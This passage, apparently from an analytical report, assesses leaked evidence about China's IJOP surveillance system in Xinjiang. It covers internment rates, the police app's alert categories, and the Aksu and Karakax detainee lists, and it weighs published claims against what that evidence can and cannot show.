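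The standard also required officials, in doubtful cases, to intern the person first and continue checking in the camp. The word "first" in Bulletin No. 2 suggests that internment was meant to be temporary, but five months later the telegram set a minimum stay of one year.

Bulletin No. 14 follows similar logic, though it does not use the phrase, when it calls people who are difficult to check "risks within risks". Missing information counted against them. The bulletin also prescribes milder treatment for people with some standing. A public official whom the check had cleared still had to settle the matter with his employer and sign a guarantee, while a student would get "criticism and education". The bulletin has no comparable instruction for farmers or shopkeepers.

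ICIJ overstated the rule when it wrote that the documents call for arrest in almost any circumstance unless officials can rule out suspicion. Bulletin No. 9 orders action only against people whom officials suspect of terrorism, and the orders in Nos. 2 and 20 apply to particular lists. Border police in many countries also turn people away on suspicion alone, so the orders on visas are less unusual than the orders to intern. But in the week covered by No. 14, officials sent 22 people to camps for every one they criminally detained, as one would expect if they applied the rule widely.

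### Did officials detain almost everyone?

According to Bulletin No. 14, officials detained 16,389 people, or 67 per cent of those the system identified, and were "temporarily unable" to detain another 5,508. The Irish Times concluded from the bulletin's figures that officials had judged "almost everyone" the system identified to be worthy of detention or internment, and had chosen the rest for closer surveillance. The phrase "almost everyone" depends on including the 5,508, which brings the share to 90 per cent.

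The word "temporarily" gives some support for adding them, since it implies that officials meant to detain these people later. But many of the listed problems would have stopped officials from checking the person at all. They could not have decided that someone should be interned if they did not know who he was, and some of the people listed were dead. It is safer to count only the 18,485 people for whom the bulletin records a decision. Officials detained 89 per cent of them and put the other 11 per cent under surveillance. The newspaper's conclusion is therefore roughly right for the people officials managed to check, but not for the whole list.

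### Extending the weekly rate

If officials had interned 15,683 people a week from June 2017, the total would have reached a million about 15 months later, in September 2018. Outside estimates were reaching that figure around the same time, but there are several reasons to doubt that this match shows IJOP filled the camps.

The week was probably not a normal one. It began on 19 June, the day Zhu, on a visit to Kizilsu, called for the region to push data to the prefectures "actively and quantitatively" and to track the results. Officials may have been working through names that had built up over months or years, as they were in the other bulletins, where the searches go back to 2015 or 2016. If so, the rate would have fallen once they had cleared the backlog. If Kashgar had kept up its rate of 11,165 people a week for a year, it would have interned about 19 per cent of its adults, more than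 Zenz assumed even for his upper limit.

The rate can't safely be extended to the rest of Xinjiang either. The four prefectures are in the Uyghur heartland and had 77 per cent of the Zapya users with harmful tags, so the north would have added far fewer names than its population suggests. Officials also had other ways of choosing people. ICIJ mentions reports that police in some villages had orders to round up nearly 40 per cent of the adults, a quota set without reference to how many names were on a list.

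The bulletin shows that IJOP's lists could lead to more than 2,000 people a day being sent to the camps in one part of the region. That rate is compatible with an internment campaign on the scale that Zenz and others estimated, but it does not show what share of all detainees the system picked.

### Errors and overruled flags

Nobody can calculate an error rate from Bulletin No. 14, because it records only what officials did and has no independent measure of who was dangerous. It also has no category for people flagged by mistake. Officials may have cleared the people in some of the 419 unexplained cases, but those cases may equally have still been open on the day of the report. The bulletin also omits the number of people screened, so readers cannot compare the flagged names with the population they came from, as they can for Zapya.

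It is also uncertain how much officials used their own judgement. Mulvenon, who had vouched for the files, told ICIJ that IJOP substitutes artificial intelligence for human judgement. The bulletins do not fully support his claim, since they contain orders for officials to visit people, question them and choose a measure, and criticism of officials who did this badly. But officials who followed the "ruled out" rule had little discretion to let anyone go, and a three-day deadline left them little time to look for reasons to do so.

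Hotan sent 75 per cent of the people on its list to camps, while Kizilsu sent 28 per cent. Local officials may have made different choices, or the people on Hotan's list may have had more tags or more serious ones, in which case its officials were only following the instructions. It is similarly unclear why 2,096 people were put under surveillance instead of being sent to camps. Officials may have chosen to spare them, or the instructions may have required nothing harsher for people with their tags. Distinguishing these explanations would require records that show both why each person was flagged and what officials decided.

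## What the police app and later detainee lists show

The bulletins name only a few of the things that could make someone a suspect. The phone app that police and other officials used to receive IJOP's alerts and report back is a fuller source. *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) describes what Human Rights Watch learned by reverse engineering a copy. Two leaked files, the Aksu List and the Karakax List, give the reasons officials recorded for detaining particular people, which can be compared with the app's categories.

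### The study of the app

Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the app in early 2018, when it was publicly available. Cure53, a security company in Berlin, reverse engineered it. The version dates from 20 November 2017, five months after the bulletins. The researchers recreated dozens of screens and read the source code for pages they could not recreate. They had no username or password and did not connect to the police servers, so they saw the forms that officials filled in but no real cases. The central system, which selects people to flag, remained "largely a black box".

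The app is almost certainly real. Its digital certificate matched that of another app that the same developer, then a CETC subsidiary, had officially released, and a certificate is much harder to forge than a signature on paper. Human Rights Watch also showed the screenshots to a person who knew the app, and he recognised it. The study is therefore good evidence of what officials had to look for in late 2017, but it cannot show how often each alert occurred or how many alerts ended in detention.

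### Following one flag

Officials used the app mainly to enter personal data, file reports on people, vehicles, objects or events they found suspicious, and carry out "investigative missions" that the central system sent them. The data forms covered details such as height, blood type and political affiliation, which the system linked to the person's national identity number. Officials first selected where they were collecting the information, from options that included home visits, the street and the camps.

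Buying petrol for a borrowed car could set off a mission. Since July 2016, petrol stations in Xinjiang have had equipment that reads number plates, and drivers have had to swipe their identity cards before filling up. IJOP compares the buyer with the car's registered owner. If they differ, it alerts nearby officials, who must investigate, choose a reason for the mismatch from a menu and decide whether the case is suspicious.

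Human Rights Watch could not recreate the form for this alert. A similar form, for second-hand cars and cars on a watch list, lists innocent reasons such as borrowing from family, business use or an unfinished change of ownership. It also includes instructions for officials to search the car for forbidden items and check phones for suspicious software, so a check on a car's ownership could lead to a search of the driver's phone.

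The petrol station alert does not contain an order to detain anyone, but some checkpoint alerts do. When the system recognises a person by face, identity card or phone, the alert can include an instruction to collect information, hold the person for interrogation or arrest them immediately. An arrest order might simply come from a police watch list, in which case someone had already decided on the arrest.

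A flag could also restrict a person's life without leading to detention in a camp. One man told Human Rights Watch that he moved around freely for a week after his release from detention, until he set off an alarm at a shopping mall. The police told him that they updated the list daily and that he should avoid public places.

### What counted as suspicious

Most of the missions concern ordinary changes in people's lives:

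| What set off the alert | What officials had to find out |
|---|---|
| "Unusual" electricity use | Whether the person had new appliances, was renovating, was a farmer or had tools with no reasonable domestic use |
| A phone, identity card or vehicle had gone "off-grid" | Why the system had lost track of it |
| A trip abroad had lasted "too long" | The country, the reason for the trip and the person's contacts there |
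| A person had moved into or out of an area | When and why they had moved, and whom they were with |
| A relative had a new phone number | Why the relative had changed it |

The app also treats 51 network tools as suspicious. Most are foreign messaging services, such as WhatsApp, Telegram and Skype, and many of the others are virtual private networks (VPNs), which can get around internet censorship. Using them is not a crime under Chinese law. Zapya, the file-sharing app in Bulletin No. 20, is not among the 51, so the app's menus do not list everything the police were looking for.

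In the app, "913" is the code name for a crackdown on people with forbidden content or software on their phones. The "9.13" in Bulletin No. 9 probably refers to the same crackdown.

A separate menu lists 36 "person types" for special attention. Some are religious, such as unofficial imams and people who collected money for mosques "with enthusiasm". Others include people who have stopped using smartphones and people who avoid their neighbours and seldom use the front door. The menu also covers households whose electricity meter number is missing from the data officials collected on a home visit, so an official's mistake could count against the family.

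Only a few of the types have an obvious connection with violence, such as relatives of suicide bombers and people who know how to make explosives. Human Rights Watch concluded that countering genuine terrorism was not a central goal of the system. The types alone don't prove this, because a government afraid of attacks might also suspect a very broad range of people. But they contradict official claims that the system targets terrorists "with precision".

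The menus also suggest that IJOP had less information than its reputation implied. Officials looking for a missing phone could record that its owner had left Xinjiang, which Human Rights Watch took to mean that IJOP might not be connected to police systems elsewhere in China. The menu for missing identity cards includes "subjected to political education" and "subjected to criminal detention". If officials needed those options, IJOP was sometimes losing track of people the state had detained.

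### Scoring the officials

The app also monitors the officials who use it. It logs their location when they submit information, rates their progress on IJOP tasks on a "my score" screen, and lets their superiors track that progress on a "leader supervision" screen. One official complained that colleagues had worked so hard on these tasks that their eyes were red. Officials from ethnic minorities also risked detention, since those detained in the campaign included officials considered disloyal.

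Officials under this pressure did not necessarily check carefully. Human Rights Watch's *China Big Data Program Targets Xinjiang’s Muslims* (2020) quotes an official who had carried out IJOP checks and was interviewed in mid-2019. He said that when the system lost track of a villager, officials would ask whether the villager had just been working in the fields and record that everything was fine. They could not have finished the checks if they had taken them all seriously.

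He said that in the early days, the village committee and police took people into custody if officials had marked them as suspicious. Later, officials rarely did so. He also described arrest quotas, which led officials to pick up drunkards, street fighters and "people who are lazy" and accuse them of extremism. This is one anonymous account, but it fits the complaints about "mediocre handling" in Bulletin No. 14. It suggests that once someone had been flagged, an official's mark could decide the case.

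### Rules or machine learning

Mulvenon described IJOP to ICIJ as a "machine-learning, artificial intelligence, command and control" platform and a "cybernetic brain". A machine-learning program finds patterns in past data instead of following rules that people have written. If IJOP chose suspects this way, it might flag someone for a combination of habits that no official had listed.

Some evidence suggests that the authorities wanted such a system. In March 2016 CETC announced a contract for a big data program that would flag unusual behaviour to predict terrorism. The next year it opened a laboratory in Urumqi with police researchers, and the laboratory's list of research topics suggests an interest in predicting behaviour from phone and checkpoint data. But these were plans and publicity, and ICIJ gives no technical evidence for Mulvenon's description. Its own article calls the algorithm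 "as-yet-unknown".

Human Rights Watch found that much of IJOP seemed to work through simple conditional statements of the form "if a, then b". The car alert is one example. Another is a set of alerts about relatives of people who have gone abroad, with separate categories for absences of three days, 30 days, half a year and a year. Somebody seems to have chosen these limits, rather than a program discovering them as patterns.

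This evidence is limited because the app displays only the result. An alert for "unusual" electricity use would look the same to an official whether it came from a fixed limit or a statistical model. Human Rights Watch acknowledged that it could not tell how far the central system used big data algorithms. The "harmful weights" in Bulletin No. 14 do not show whether it used them either, because people can set weights by hand or a program can learn them. Officials' answers in the app could have served as training data, but the study gives no sign that anyone used them this way. If officials often ticked whatever closed the case, a program would have learned little from their answers about who was dangerous.

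IJOP uses artificial intelligence to identify people, which is a different task from deciding whether they are a threat. Some of its cameras have facial recognition, and the app can compare a face with an identity photo. The app also contains log-in code from the facial recognition company Face++, but Human Rights Watch confirmed that the code does not work, and the company denies any relationship with IJOP.

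Human Rights Watch's account is therefore better supported for the flags that appear in the app. Mulvenon could still be right about some of the central system's analysis. But the forms, like the bulletins, leave officials to decide whether a case needs further investigation, which is evidence against his reported claim that the system replaced human judgment.

### The Aksu List

The Aksu List is a spreadsheet, titled "List of IJOP Trainees", of more than 2,000 detainees from one part of Aksu Prefecture. An anonymous source in Xinjiang sent it to Radio Free Asia in late 2018, which gave it to Human Rights Watch in 2020. It gives each person's detention date, a short reason for the detention and the number of the batch in which IJOP picked them out.

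Human Rights Watch withheld the exact location and some of the figures to protect the source, so outsiders cannot repeat its analysis. But Uyghurs abroad identified 18 people on the list as close relatives. The researchers also dialed a foreign phone number in the entry for a woman they call Ms T, and her sister answered.

The system had flagged Ms T for "links to sensitive countries" after she received four calls from the same number in March 2017. The entry gives their length to the second. Her flag seems to come from a rule applied to phone records, as do entries about Zapya, phones that people repeatedly switched off, and identity cards that did not match their users. But most people on the list came under suspicion because of their relationships, their communications, or someone they had travelled or stayed with.

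About 10 per cent were held for "terrorism" or "extremism", but their entries contain no allegation of violence or a plot. Around four fifths of this group were merely related to someone who had shared forbidden material or been detained on such grounds.

Other reasons could hardly have come from a sensor. One man had studied the Quran in the mid-1980s and let his wife wear a veil in the early 2000s. Another had not paid rent on his land. For some people, the reason was "unstable thoughts" or simply being young and untrustworthy. Neighbours, informants or officials must have supplied much of this, either to IJOP or during the check that followed. Officials applied the "ruled out" standard from the bulletins to one man and sent him to a camp because they could not eliminate their suspicion of him.

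The list cannot show how often a flag led to detention, because everyone on it was a detainee whom IJOP had apparently flagged. It omits people whom officials cleared and people they detained without a flag. It does show that neutral-sounding criteria produced ethnically uneven results. Human Rights Watch is confident that everyone on the list is Uyghur, although Uyghurs make up only about 80 per cent of the area's residents. Han Chinese also switch off phones and borrow identity cards, so either the system or the officials must have treated them differently.

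### The Karakax List

The Karakax List, from a county in Hotan Prefecture, shows more about officials' decisions. It is a 137-page table about 311 people who had been in camps and had relatives abroad who had not returned. Abdulaheb gave it to Zenz days after the China Cables appeared, and it came from the same source inside Xinjiang as the Cables. Zenz matched 337 identities in it to other records. Most of the matches came from his own cache of local files, which outsiders cannot check, but 33 identity numbers also appeared in data from SenseNets, a Chinese facial recognition company that had left a database unsecured.

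Uyghur Human Rights Project's *Ideological Transformation* (2020), an analysis by an advocacy group in the United States, counted the recorded reasons for interning the 311. Some people had more than one. The most common were:

| Recorded reason | People |
|---|---|
| Breaking birth limits | 115 |
| "Unsafe" person born in the 1980s, 1990s or 2000s | 91 |
| Earlier conviction or other offence | 40 |
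| Beard or veil, including a wife's veil | 33 |
| Applied for a passport | 25 |
| Religious practice | 23 |
| Travel abroad | 20 |

Zenz also included 173 relatives and other contacts who had been in camps, which brought the total to 484. He sorted the reasons for their detention into eight overlapping categories, and "IJOP push notification" ranked only sixth. That ranking probably understates the system's role. For example, having too many children is one of the app's 36 person types, so some people whose entries mention only birth limits may also have come to officials' attention through IJOP.

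The system also depended on information from officials. Zenz describes a circular process in which the village work teams that checked IJOP's flags also supplied it with information about households. The teams met in the evenings to discuss what they had learned. In June 2017, one team in Uqturpan County reported that 54 "untrustworthy" people had been sent to a "legal system school" as a result of such meetings. A flag could therefore repeat an official's earlier suspicion, and a recorded reason does not show whether the flag or the suspicion came first.

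Officials had labelled 116 of the 484 detainees "untrustworthy", and for 88 of them this was effectively the only reason for detention. Most of the 116 were given the label because of the decade in which they were born, which required no machine learning and little judgment about the individual.

Officials overruled an IJOP flag at least once. According to the Uyghur Human Rights Project, the system had flagged the woman in entry 13, but after her employer vouched for her, officials did not intern her. The system also identified a neighbour of the person in entry 14 as living or travelling with high-risk people, and officials sent the neighbour to a camp. These cases do not show how often officials overruled flags.

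Officials had more visible discretion over release. About three quarters of the 311 ended with a verdict of release, and another 13 per cent only had to complete a minimum one-year term. Officials weighed the behaviour of detainees' families in 60 per cent of cases. They kept one detainee in custody partly because his relatives had not attended flag-raising ceremonies on time. In another case they recommended release, reversed the decision because the family's relationships were "complicated", then recommended release again and reversed that too. Staff also had to consult IJOP, but the verdicts mostly record officials' opinions of people's thoughts and conduct.

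The original reason for internment still mattered. Officials ordered further internment for 25 per cent of people with a religious reason on their record, but for only 3 per cent of those whose sole reason was being "untrustworthy". Zenz ran a regression on age and three types of reason, estimating the effect of each while holding the others constant. Only religion had a statistically significant effect, and the model left most of the variation unexplained. He attributed the rest mainly to how officials judged detainees and their families, which is plausible, but he did not include those judgments in the model.

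Neither list is typical of all detainees. The Karakax List covers people with relatives abroad, and about 90 per cent of them were men, as in Zenz's Yarkand data. Roughly half of those on the Aksu List were women. Phone and travel records might have led the police to women more often than village officials' suspicions did, but Karakax and Aksu may also have had different policies.

Of the 320 people on the Karakax List with a recorded date, 44 per cent entered a camp between April and June 2017. Zenz concluded that the week covered by Bulletin No. 14 fell in a peak season and was probably not representative of later months.

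### How IJOP had changed by 2020

By 2020 the authorities were using IJOP for more than choosing detainees. Government reports from 2018 and 2019, cited by Human Rights Watch, describe officials using its data to vet police recruits, applicants for poverty relief and candidates for model party member. In Turpan they used it to select politically reliable people for "labour transfer", a programme that sends Uyghurs to work in factories elsewhere in China, often under coercion. IJOP was also connected to databases of second-hand car sales, and traders had to check the identity of the buyer and seller.

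These records show that the system was still in use in 2019 and had spread to other parts of government. They are too old to show whether it is still running in 2026 or whether its methods have become more sophisticated since the 2017 version of the app.

Preliminary evidence suggests that IJOP also spread beyond Xinjiang. A procurement document from January 2020 shows that CETC built a system of the same name in Yinchuan, the capital of Ningxia, for 281 million RMB (about $43 million). Ningxia has China's highest concentration of Hui Muslims, and the authorities had been closing mosques and Arabic schools in Hui areas since 2019. Human Rights Watch could not find out how the Yinchuan police were using the system, and CETC did not answer its questions. The document does not show that the police adopted Xinjiang's criteria or used the system to send people to camps.
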